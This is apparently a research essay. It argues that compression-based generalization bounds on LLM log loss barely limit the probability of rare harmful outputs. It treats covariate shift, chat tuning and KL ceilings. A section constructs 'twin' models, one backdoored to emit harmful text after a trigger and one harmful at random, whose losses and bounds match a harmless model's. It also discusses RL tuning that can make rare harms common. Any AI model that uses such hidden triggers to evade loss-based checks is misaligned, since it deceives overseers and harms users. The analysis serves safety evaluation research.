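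A context here means all the text in the document before the token being predicted. Lotfi and colleagues join the documents into one stream but prevent the model from using text from earlier documents. A question halfway down a forum page is therefore a different context from the same question on its own.

The document-level theorem covers new contexts, but its bounds were useful only for models that wrote poor English. Useful bounds for models that write better text have so far covered less.

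Lotfi and colleagues argue that a bound on old contexts does measure generalization, because the next token is usually uncertain. Many words have synonyms, and almost anything can begin a sentence. Suppose half of all writers continue "I really like" with "chocolate" and half with "coffee", and a model has memorized the one document that has "chocolate". With 10% smoothing, its loss is 0.15 bits on "chocolate" and about 19 bits on "coffee", or 9.5 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the best predictor. A model that had only memorized its corpus would have a high loss when the next tokens were redrawn, so a low bound shows that the model has learned something beyond the particular words it saw.

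To check how uncertain next tokens are, the team computed the entropy of LLaMA2-7B's predictions on contexts from Amber, using the model as a stand-in for the unknown true distribution. The entropy was high for many tokens. It tended to fall as the context grew, but at position 768 it was still about as high as at position 128.

They also used LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens and estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity on other texts. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only four models, all from one family, and nearly any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with performance.

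The defense answers the charge of memorization, but it is weaker where the context nearly fixes the next token, as in a famous quotation. Redrawing then returns the same token, so the test adds little to the training loss. The defense also doesn't extend the bound to contexts outside the corpus. If an engineer changed the model's predictions only after those contexts, the quantity in the theorem would stay the same. Developers don't deliberately train such models, and some elaborate versions would increase the compressed size and so loosen the bound, but ruling them out requires other evidence.

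Even if a prompt exactly matched a training context, the first token the model generated would usually create a context that is not in the corpus. The theorem covers only the prediction of a single token, not the errors that build up over a long output.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "constrain only the token-wise generalization gap". They find it intuitive that good predictions over training contexts should lead to good predictions over whole sequences, but say that the connection is not well understood. They also suggest that log loss on natural text "may be less pertinent" than comparing the quality of model-generated text with that of natural text. Log loss measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, but a harmful output is written by the model and may be something that no person in the corpus would have written.

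### From the corpus to users' prompts

The term "training contexts" can mislead. Meta has not disclosed what LLaMA2 was trained on, so Lotfi and colleagues scored the models on Amber, a public mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. This is legitimate because the theorem doesn't require the model to have been trained on the text used to score it. But the bound then applies to contexts from Amber, and how much it limits the loss on what people type into a chatbot is a separate question.

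Statisticians call this problem covariate shift when the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) measure the shift by dividing how common an input is in the new setting by how common it is in the training data. If this ratio never exceeds B, the shift is "B-bounded".

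Write P(c) for the share of context c in the corpus, U(c) for its share in use, and ℓ(c) for the model's expected loss after it. Then

average loss in use = Σ U(c) ℓ(c) = Σ P(c) × [U(c)/P(c)] × ℓ(c) ≤ B × Σ P(c) ℓ(c)

The last step replaces each ratio with B, which is valid because log loss is never negative. So if no context is more than B times as frequent in use as in the corpus, the average loss in use is at most B times the average loss on the corpus.

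If even one context is 3.5 times as common in use as in the text the bound covers, LLaMA2-7B's bound rises from 4.28 bits to 14.98. Uniform guessing scores 14.97, so the guarantee becomes vacuous. Coding questions, homework and requests for medical advice are surely over-represented among chatbot prompts by more than that. The same multiplication could be applied to the KL divergence, which is smaller than the loss, but the only certain limit on the KL divergence is the loss itself.

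Ma and colleagues call a uniform limit on the ratio "a stringent condition" and also study a weaker one, a limit on the average of the squared ratio. Here the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality takes the place of the simple replacement by B:

average loss in use ≤ √(average squared ratio × average squared loss)

Both averages on the right are over the corpus. Suppose one context makes up a millionth of the corpus and a thousandth of use, and everything else keeps nearly the same share. Then B is 1,000, and the simple step gives a useless limit of 4,280 bits. The average squared ratio, however, is only about 2. If the largest possible loss is 19 bits, the average squared loss is at most 19 × 4.28, or 81, and the limit in use is about 12.7 bits, which is still better than guessing. So a modest change in a rare topic's share need not remove the guarantee on the average, though a limit of 12.7 bits has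 little practical use.

Neither condition helps when a prompt is absent from the corpus. P(c) is then zero but U(c) is not, so the ratio and the average of its square are both infinite. This usually happens in the token-level theorem, because P(c) is nonzero only for the 1.2 trillion contexts in the corpus, and hardly any real conversation will match one of them from the first token on.

The ratio is also large for short prompts that do occur in Amber. Suppose an exact question makes up one in a million chatbot prompts, and 100 documents in Amber begin with it. Its share of the contexts is 100 in 1.2 trillion, so its share of chatbot prompts is 12,000 times larger.

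Exact matches may be too strict a standard, since a new question about chemistry resembles thousands of old ones and the model will probably treat it similarly. This is a large part of why language models are useful, but relying on it requires an added assumption. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that the function to be learned is smooth in a precise sense, so that data about one input constrains the answer at its neighbors. Nobody has shown that an equivalent assumption holds for harmful completions. Angell and colleagues rewrote queries while keeping their meaning, and the probability of a harmful answer still shifted by orders of magnitude.

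The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which weights each training example in proportion to its ratio. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the ratio is either uniformly bounded or unbounded but known exactly. Chatbot prompts satisfy neither assumption, and weighting cannot help where the corpus contains no examples.

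A more basic difficulty is that covariate shift assumes each context has a correct distribution of next tokens, which stays the same in the new setting. In a corpus, that distribution comes from what people write next. On web text, the likely continuation of a question may be another question or an insult. After a user's prompt, only the model writes the next token, so somebody has to choose whose replies count as the standard, such as those of careful human experts, before a log loss can be defined.

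### Models that train further

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses one that was trained further after pretraining. For LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight, chat tuning loosens the bound by about a quarter of a bit at every model size, because the chat models are worse at predicting ordinary text.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern more widely. The researchers compared Llama 2 and another open model, OLMo, with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. On nine collections of text, the tuned models were consistently worse at predicting the next token. This held even for conversations with chat assistants, and even after the researchers trained each model further on the collection being tested.

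Li and colleagues' explanation is that a tuned model concentrates its probability on its own way of answering. When it continues its own text, its most probable next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. They also drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, and on average the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 of a tuned model's 100 answers. They think an agent has to make its later text predictable to write a coherent long answer, whereas a predictor of web text has to spread its probability over the many things strangers might write.

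A chat model has a looser bound because it no longer imitates web text, and the bound doesn't depend on what it does instead. For example, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a hateful web page, so a model that learns to refuse has higher log loss on web text. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the Llama 2 models, found that 24.60% of the 70B base model's outputs on the ToxiGen benchmark were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version, which has the looser bound.

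A looser bound is not a sign of safety either. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports toxicity rates of 9.3% for the Llama-2-7B base model, 6.3% for Meta's chat version and 10.0% for an "uncensored" chat version that someone else released. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rate of 4.1%, and a version that the researchers tuned further had 7.3%. Tuning a model on uncensored conversations would presumably also make it worse at predicting web text, which would loosen its bound while its behavior got worse.

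These rates also depend on the prompts. Llama 2's chat models scored close to zero on ToxiGen. But when Meta had people judge replies to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, about 4% of the 34B chat model's replies broke the safety guidelines. Meta's Llama 2 report calls safety "a long-tail issue", where even very rare cases can cause noticeable problems.

A developer can't prove a bound for a base model and count on it after reinforcement learning. The union bound covers every model at once, so the tuned model also has a bound, but it has to be computed from the tuned model's own file size and its own loss, which may not be as low as the base model's. Even a small update can do a lot of harm, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides a good example.

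They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with a program to check each answer. They first trained a strong teacher model by reinforcement learning, then distilled it into a student that differs from the base model only by a tiny set of adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. Their published penalties imply that the entire update takes up roughly a kilobyte, while the base model takes up a gigabyte even at 2 bits per weight. A kilobyte hardly changes the penalty in a compression bound, but it can change what a model does a great deal. The student's guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, depending on the subject.

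Zhu and colleagues could not reuse the pretraining bounds because a reward depends on which answer the model happens to sample, whereas log loss is determined by the text and the model. They solved this by drawing random numbers in advance. The software adds one of these numbers to each token's score (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant) and picks the token with the highest total. If the numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the usual proof applies.

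Their theorem gives a lower bound on the student's expected accuracy when it generates its own answers to new prompts. It needs no smoothing, because a reward of 0 or 1 already has a finite range. It does require a quantized update, and it covers the student, not the teacher. The guarantee lies 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. That gap is small enough for a useful guarantee about accuracy, but far too wide for one about a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

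The new prompts must also come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail if the distribution changes, unless labeled data from the new setting is available. If the model was chosen without looking at that data, the bound no longer needs a compression penalty, only a Hoeffding margin that depends on the size of the new sample.

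## From average loss to a ceiling on the probability of one behavior

A limit on average log loss barely limits the probability of a harmful event, even if the bound covers the exact model people use and holds for new documents, and users' prompts resemble the openings of those documents. To derive a limit on that probability, one subtracts the entropy of the text from the loss, sums the difference over the tokens of a response, and then compares the probability of the harmful event under the model with its probability in the text.

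Let P be the distribution of real text and M the model. We want a ceiling on q, the probability that the model's continuation of a prompt falls in the harmful event A. Let p be the same probability for a real continuation, with both probabilities averaged over prompts.

### Subtracting the entropy

Lotfi and colleagues published a bound of 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, which is 2.97 nats. If the entropy of the text were 1.5 nats per token, the KL divergence would be at most 1.47 nats per token.

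But nobody can prove such a figure. The subtraction needs a lower bound on the entropy, and a model's loss gives only an upper bound. Text that looks random might follow a hidden rule, as the output of a pseudorandom number generator does. The provable limit on the KL divergence therefore stays at 2.97 nats per token.

### Adding up over a response

A harmful event concerns whole responses, so the divergence has to cover whole responses too. Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the KL divergence follows a chain rule:

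K = the sum over positions t of the average KL divergence at position t, given the real text before it

If the tokens of a response are about as hard to predict as other tokens, the value for a 500-token response is 500 times the per-token value, so K is at most 1,483 nats for LLaMA2-7B.

The divergence also grows with length in experiments. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task with solutions of three different lengths, and the divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to the length.

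### From a divergence to one event

According to the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes into groups never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. Merge all responses into two groups, those in A and those outside it, and the inequality becomes

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K

If real text never contains A, then p = 0, the first term vanishes, and what remains is −ln(1 − q) ≤ K. Solving for q gives the ceiling:

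q ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

A more direct argument gives the same ceiling. Suppose we delete the responses in A from the model's distribution and scale up all the others by 1/(1 − q), so that the probabilities still add up to one. Every real response lies outside A, so the loss on each falls by exactly −ln(1 − q). No model can have a lower average loss than P itself, so the original excess K must be at least −ln(1 − q). The ceiling can't be lowered without further information, because a model that copies P perfectly except for a probability q of misbehaving reaches it.

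For small K, 1 − e^(−K) almost equals K. An excess of one millionth of a nat per response therefore allows a harmful response about one time in a million.

Real corpora do contain harmful text, so p is usually above zero, and the ceiling has to be found numerically. With K at one millionth of a nat, it behaves like this:

| Frequency of A in real text | Ceiling on the model's probability of A |
|---|---|
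| Never | 1.00 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.01 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 3.1 in a million |
| 1 in a thousand | 1,045 in a million |

The ceiling is about K when p, the probability of A in the corpus, is much smaller than K, and slightly above p when p is much larger than K. Even a perfect predictor, with K = 0, would produce harmful text as often as it appears in the corpus.

Textbooks more often use Pinsker's inequality to get from KL divergence to probabilities. It limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, to √(K/2). So q is at most p + √(K/2). This bound is far too weak for rare events because it has to hold for every event, including those with a probability near one half. For those events, a difference of d between the two probabilities requires a K of only about 2d² nats. For an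 event that never occurs in real text, a difference of q requires about q nats, which is far more than 2q² when q is small. To guarantee that q is at most one in a million, K must be half a million times smaller with Pinsker's inequality than with the data-processing inequality.

### The ceilings in numbers

The table assumes a 500-token response and an event that real text never contains.

| Excess loss per token (nats) | K for the response (nats) | Ceiling on q | Ceiling from Pinsker's inequality |
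|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 (bound for LLaMA2-7B) | 1,483 | 1 − 10⁻⁶⁴⁴ | none |
| 1.8 (penalty in the worked example of Finzi and colleagues) | 900 | 1 − 10⁻³⁹¹ | none |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 0.00002 | 0.01 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,400 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in ten billion | 1 in 141,000 |

The published bound for LLaMA2-7B is compatible with a model that gives a harmful response essentially every time, and the length of the response is only part of the reason. Even for a single-token response, such as a "yes" where real text always has "no", the ceiling on its probability is 95%.

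A ceiling of one in a million requires an excess of no more than 2 billionths of a nat per token. The penalty in Finzi and colleagues' example is 1.8 nats, about 900 million times too large. More data would not close the gap in practice. For their smoothing term, √(2C), to fall to 2 billionths of a nat, C (the model's compressed size per training token) would have to fall from 1/9 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. A model of the same size would need over 50 million billion times as much text to reach that value.

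### With no slack at all

Even if a better theorem removed the penalty entirely, so that the guaranteed loss equaled the true loss, the ceiling would still be indistinguishable from 1. At a typical loss of 2 nats per token, and with the entropy unknown, the provable K for a 500-token response would still be 1,000 nats.

Suppose we also know the entropy exactly. That leaves the model's real excess loss, which nobody can measure directly, but later models give a lower bound on it. A later model's loss on the same text can't be below the entropy, so the earlier model's excess loss is at least the difference between the two losses.

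*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives values from OpenAI's loss curve of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. If these are nats per token on the same code, GPT-4o's excess was at least 0.028 nats per token, or 14 nats over 500 tokens. The ceiling on the behavior's probability is then 99.9999% or higher. If the figures are in bits, it is 99.99%. GPT-4.5's ceiling is no lower, because a later OpenAI model reached about 0.76, so GPT-4.5's excess was at least 0.116 per token.

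This method gives no floor for the newest model until a better one appears. But an excess anywhere near 2 billionths of a nat would be surprising in today's best models. Kaplan's published loss curve for Anthropic's models falls over time, as OpenAI's does. If the next model improves on the current one by just 0.001 nats per token, the current one's ceiling is at least 39% for a 500-token response.

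Learning from a limited amount of text leaves some excess. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with a single adjustable number. For any method of fitting that number to n examples of length T, some data distribution makes K at least T/(4n) with a probability of at least one in four. For nine million documents of 500 tokens each, roughly the size of OpenWebText, this lower bound is 14 millionths of a nat. Language models have billions of parameters, but even a model with one parameter can miss the target by a factor of 14.

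Measuring the average loss could not practically reach this precision either. If the loss varies by about 2 nats from token to token, the average over n tokens has a typical error of 2/√n nats. Reducing that error to 2 billionths of a nat would take 10¹⁸ tokens, nearly a million times as many as in Amber, the corpus used for the LLaMA2 bounds.

A defender of log loss could object that the ceiling describes a bizarre model, one that predicts real text perfectly and spends its entire excess on harm. Real models surely lose most of their excess on ordinary things such as names, numbers and choices of wording, so q is probably far below the ceiling. This is very likely true, but the loss provides no evidence for it. Let M′ be the model with the harmful responses deleted and the rest scaled up. If real text never contains A, then

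K = KL divergence from P to M′ + [−ln(1 − q)]

The first term is the excess from ordinary errors. If K is 14 nats and q is one in a million, harm accounts for one millionth of a nat of that total. Inferring q from K would require knowing the excess from ordinary errors to within a millionth of a nat. Confidence that q is small has to come from other evidence, such as tests of the behavior.

### The asymmetry of log loss

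Log loss is a good training objective partly because it punishes a model severely for ruling out something that happens. It hardly punishes a model for allowing something that never happens. The exact costs, with all other predictions perfect, are:

| Frequency of A in real text | Model's probability of A | Excess loss per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.020 |
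| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | infinite |
| Never | 1 in a million | 0.000001 |
| Never | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Never | 1 in 100 | 0.010 |

Probability wasted on A increases the loss only by leaving less for everything else, and taking a thousandth from everything else adds about a thousandth of a nat. At 2 nats per token, a 500-token response has a loss of about 1,000 nats, so eliminating a harmful behavior that occurs once in a thousand responses would reduce the loss by one part in a million. Training on text does lower the probability of unseen responses, since raising the probability of each real response takes probability from all others, but removing what remains would barely reduce the loss.

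Chen and colleagues use a two-outcome example to show how severe KL divergence can be. Suppose one outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each draw, and the training set has a thousand examples. There is about a 37% chance that this outcome never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, the model that fits the data best gives it probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite even though the model is wrong on only about one draw in a thousand.

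The KL divergence from M to P, with the two distributions swapped, has the opposite asymmetry, which would be more useful to anyone who wants to prevent harm. It is infinite if the model ever does something that real text never does, but it can stay small even if the model leaves out some of what people write. Computing it requires the probability that real writers would produce the model's text, which nobody knows, whereas log loss requires only samples of real text, which are plentiful.

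*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves such a ceiling for a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The program keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it has the demonstrator act instead. The guarantee therefore comes from changing how the program acts and having a human available, and it also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models.

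### Compounding errors

The chain rule uses contexts from real text, but a deployed model continues its own text, where one mistake may lead to more. The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors compound and gives a bound on how much worse the program can do than the expert. The bound grows with the square of the task's length.

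Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in situations that the expert would reach. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is then at most tε. After a mistake, the program may be in a situation that no recording covers, and it may get every later step wrong. Summing this bound over T steps gives an expected number of errors on the order of T²ε, compared with Tε if someone returned the program to the expert's path after each mistake.

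Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of this from sequence prediction and give a formula for its expected number of errors. The formula matches a process in which every output after a mistake is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, the program makes about 92 errors on average, compared with half an error if it always saw the correct previous output. Their solution is to let the program act, have the expert label the situations it reaches, and retrain it on the enlarged dataset. For a language model, an expert would have to supply the right next word after the model's own mistakes.

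However, compounding errors do not raise the ceiling 1 − e^(−K), because K compares distributions over complete responses, including everything the model writes after going wrong. To reach an unfamiliar context, the model first has to depart from real text, and K already includes that departure. The ceiling then holds however badly the model behaves afterward. One factor of T in T² comes from the chain rule. The second comes from counting each later error separately, which doesn't apply here because each response as a whole is either in the harmful event or not.

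### Log loss on whole sequences

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that compounding is less of a problem than the T² result suggests, provided that the program trains on log loss. Minimizing log loss over complete demonstrations amounts to finding the candidate that makes the recordings most probable. They measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance, D², which is the sum of (√P − √M)² over all possible sequences. It lies between 0 and 2 and never exceeds the KL divergence. If the expert's own policy is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

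D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations. The length T doesn't appear in the formula, and no smoothing is necessary, because D² stays finite when log loss doesn't.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the program's extra cost is at most 4R × D², where R is the largest total cost of one attempt. The proof compares whole attempts. Until the program and the expert first differ, they are in the same situation, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whether it is measured on the expert's path or the program's. If each of the T steps can cost up to 1, then R = T and this bound grows with T instead of T².

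This result depends on conditions that human text doesn't clearly meet. The number of candidates must not grow quickly with the length of the task, which holds for a transformer because it uses the same weights at every position. The expert must also be among the candidates, and no known model reproduces the distribution of human writing exactly. If the best candidate is only close to the expert, the bound depends on how one measures closeness. With the ordinary error rate per step, the factor of T comes back. Foster and colleagues avoid that factor by using a stricter measure on whole sequences, the chi-squared divergence, but this divergence is always at least e^K − 1. If the best available model had a K of 14 nats per response, the divergence would be over a million, and the guarantee would be empty.

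Human writers also don't continue the same text the same way every time. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that when penalties add up over the T steps, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T², even if the program can consult the expert. This matters less for a rare harmful event, because the extra term depends on how much the expert's penalty varies, and it varies very little if the expert almost never causes harm.

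Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory, with one exception. When the program copied a simulated walking robot or a player of an Atari game, the gap between its performance and the expert's didn't grow significantly with the length of the task. The gap did grow on a task closer to language, closing nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and the size of the expert network's weights supports that explanation. In all the experiments, the program had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that the expert was among the candidates.

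For a single harmful event, the same distance gives a ceiling directly. Merging outcomes can't increase D² either, so √q is at most √p + D, and therefore

q ≤ 2p + 2D²

(The paper uses D² instead of 2D², which makes its bound slightly too strong. If p is one in a million and q is four in a million, D² can be as low as one in a million, and the published bound fails. The difference doesn't affect orders of magnitude.) If real text never contains the event, q is at most D².

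Suppose we had only two candidate models, one of them exactly right, and could use 1.2 billion documents to choose between them, about what Amber would hold at a thousand tokens per document. At 99% confidence, D² would be at most 9 in a billion. That would be a very low ceiling on the probability of any behavior absent from real text, whatever the length of the response.

A language model is chosen from vastly more candidates. LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight is one of 2^(14 billion) possible files, so ln N is 9.7 billion. With the same 1.2 billion documents, the formula gives an upper limit of 16 for D², which is uninformative because D² can never exceed 2. A ceiling of one in a million would require about 1.4 million documents per bit of the model's file, or 2 × 10¹⁶ documents in all, about 16 million times as many as Amber contains.

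## Models with nearly the same loss and different rare behavior

The upper limit that average loss puts on a harmful behavior is so high that it rules out almost nothing. A better argument could not get much more from the same bound, because for any harmless model we can describe harmful ones with almost the same loss and compressed size, and the theorem gives all of them almost the same bound.

### Two harmful twins of a harmless model

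Suppose a model H never produces harmful text and has the same file size and measured loss as LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight. Its bound, computed as Lotfi and colleagues do on the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber corpus, is 4.28 bits per token.

Twin A makes the same predictions as H except after a trigger, such as an odd phrase, when it puts nearly all its probability on a harmful text. Suppose one billionth of the corpus, or 1,200 tokens, follows the trigger, for example 100 tokens in each of 12 documents.

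With the vocabulary and smoothing weight in the example of Finzi and colleagues, no token can have a loss above 13.1 nats, or about 19 bits. So even if twin A does as badly as possible on every affected token, its average loss rises by at most

10⁻⁹ × 13.1 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token

If the trigger never occurs in the corpus, the cost is exactly zero.

Twin A also has a slightly longer description. It can be written as H's file plus the trigger, the harmful text and a short program that switches between H and that text. At 15 bits per token, a 10-token trigger and a 200-token text take about 3,150 bits, so 5,000 bits is a reasonable guess for the whole addition. Adding 5,000 bits to the 14 billion in H's file raises the penalty of 1.2 bits by only about 0.0000002 bits.

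A twin made by changing H's weights would avoid even that small increase. A file that lists quantized weights has about the same size whatever behavior the weights produce, so the twin would have about the same penalty as H.

Twin B has no trigger. It writes something harmful in one response in 10,000, chosen at random, and otherwise behaves like H. This mixture is still a next-token predictor, because a program can compute its predictions by tracking how well the text so far fits each of its two parts. Twin B gives every possible response at least 0.9999 times the probability that H gives it, so its loss on a response is at most −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats, above H's. For a 500-token response, that is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

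If we treat 4.28 as exact and allow 5,000 extra bits for each twin, the bounds are:

| Model | Harmful behavior | Added loss (bits per token) | Added penalty (bits per token) | Bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | None | 0 | 0 | 4.2800000 |
| Twin A | Always, after the trigger | At most 0.00000002 | 0.0000002 | 4.2800002 |
| Twin B | In 1 response in 10,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000002 | 4.2800005 |

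At 2.5 billion responses a day, twin B would produce 250,000 harmful ones. Twin A's harm would depend on how often people typed the trigger, and anyone who knew it could get the harmful text every time.

Someone computing the bounds would be unlikely to see any effect of twin A on the measured loss. Lotfi and colleagues measured the loss on 10,000 randomly chosen tokens, and the chance that such a sample includes even one of the 1,200 affected tokens is about one in 100,000. A test on a million tokens of fresh text would have at most a one in a thousand chance of including an affected token. The trigger could also be far more common without moving the bound much, since the affected positions would have to make up about one token in 1,900 to raise the bound by 0.01 bits.

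Bounding the error rate instead of the log loss doesn't help either. Twin B and H almost always have the same most probable token, so their error rates are practically the same. A tighter theorem would not distinguish the three models, because their true losses are as close together as their bounds.

### Properties that the data leave open

Statisticians call a property of a model identifiable if enough data would settle whether the model has it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that many properties people value in language models are not identifiable from log loss.

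Some contexts have probability zero in real text, and the KL divergence gives no weight to what a model does after them. Two models can therefore both have a divergence of zero, and so exactly the same loss, yet complete such a context in opposite ways. Even an infinite sample of real text would not distinguish them. Twin A is an example if its trigger never occurs in real text.

Reizinger and colleagues also define an approximate form of non-identifiability for contexts that are possible but very rare. A property of a distribution P is "ε-non-identifiable" if some model lacks the property even though the KL divergence from P to that model is at most ε. Never producing harmful text is ε-non-identifiable for every ε above zero, because adding a small enough probability of harmful text to an exact copy of P keeps the divergence within ε.

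Reizinger and colleagues use the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Other researchers had proved that a perfect predictor of a certain kind of artificial text has this ability when the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second distribution that differs only after long prompts made of examples, where it ranks the second-best answer just above the best one. This adds at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log loss each time such a prompt occurs. The probability of such a prompt shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so with enough examples the total added loss falls below any chosen ε. A model can therefore have nearly the same log loss as the perfect predictor and still fail at in-context learning on the long prompts where the perfect predictor succeeds.

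Even two networks that make identical predictions can respond differently to further training, because their weights can differ. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy on other tasks after fine-tuning. So two base models with indistinguishable outputs might still behave differently after safety training.

To test the exact form of the problem, the team trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The team then gave the models eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule, so no training string could begin with them, and measured how often the completed strings still followed the first.

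Models with ordinary training balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases. For comparison, the team gave some models extra training on rule-breaking prompts followed by unbalanced completions, and others extra training on such prompts followed by balanced ones:

| Training | Validation loss | Completions with balanced letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra unbalanced examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
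| Extra balanced examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are only roughly equal, although Reizinger and colleagues describe them as the same. The gap between the second and third rows is more than twice the typical spread between training runs, and the model with the lowest loss also followed the rule most often. But the validation strings never contain the rule-breaking prompts, so what a model does after those prompts can't directly affect the loss. The small differences in loss must come from side effects of the extra training.

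### Errors that averaging hides

In the examples so far, someone had to build the unwanted behavior into the model. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that some low-loss failures arise without anyone planning them.

Their theorem concerns a simple task in which a model reads a string of bits and then has to copy it. It makes four assumptions:

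- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, and the way it encodes the positions of tokens meets a technical condition called compactness. Most methods in current use do.
- The model always outputs the most probable bit.
- No probability ever falls below some fixed positive number, so the loss on any one bit has a maximum.
- For some endless string of bits, the model copies every initial segment correctly, and it always gives the right bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin.

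It follows that for every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string wrongly, even though its average loss on that string is arbitrarily close to its loss on the correctly copied one. If the model is completely certain about the correctly copied string, its average loss on the wrongly copied strings tends to zero as they get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. An earlier theorem about transformers shows that changing a small enough fraction of a long input barely changes the model's predictions, so the model still outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place. Its loss on that bit is high, but the loss is averaged over the whole string. If the maximum loss is 13 nats per bit, one wrong bit in 10,000 adds at most 0.0013 nats to the average.

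With random sampling, the same failure is likely when the model is confident enough that a stray error anywhere in the string is unlikely. The theorem is weaker for less confident models, but those models also copy the first string less reliably.

Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to copy strings and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, both models still gave the zeros fairly high probability, but the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The average losses on the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

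The fourth assumption is demanding, since real models lose track of very long strings. The theorem shows that a model can fail on a particular input while its average loss on that same input stays low. The twins, by contrast, have a low average loss because the bad cases are rare in the corpus. The theorem doesn't imply that the wrongly copied strings are common, or that copying them wrongly does any harm.

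Another experiment by the same team suggests that choosing the lowest loss can select a worse model. They trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and saved copies throughout training. On new strings of similar length, copies with a lower loss scored better, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the copy with the best score had one of the highest losses. That copy was very confident, and confident mistakes raise log loss sharply.

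### Training an agent to stay close to an imitator

A rare behavior in a predictor matters more if later training can make it common. Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model, which imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a tuned model can stay close to the base model without staying close to what people would do.

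KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't limit the size of a third. Twin B is an example. Suppose people never do a certain harmful thing and their imitator does it in one response in 10,000. The divergence from the people to the imitator is 0.0001 nats, and the divergence between the imitator and an identical tuned model is zero. But the divergence from the tuned model to the people is infinite, because the tuned model sometimes does the harmful thing and people never do.

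If the tuned model did the harmful thing in every response, its divergence from the imitator could be as low as ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A limit of 10 nats per response would therefore allow reinforcement learning to turn a one-in-10,000 behavior into a certainty.

Their main theorem concerns new situations and assumes an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable way of predicting the data. Each predictor starts with a weight of 2^(−L), as in the prior of the compression bounds, but L is now the length of its program in bits. The imitator updates these weights as data arrives.

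Take an event that has never happened before and that a short program can describe, and a goal that a short program can score. The proof then goes as follows:

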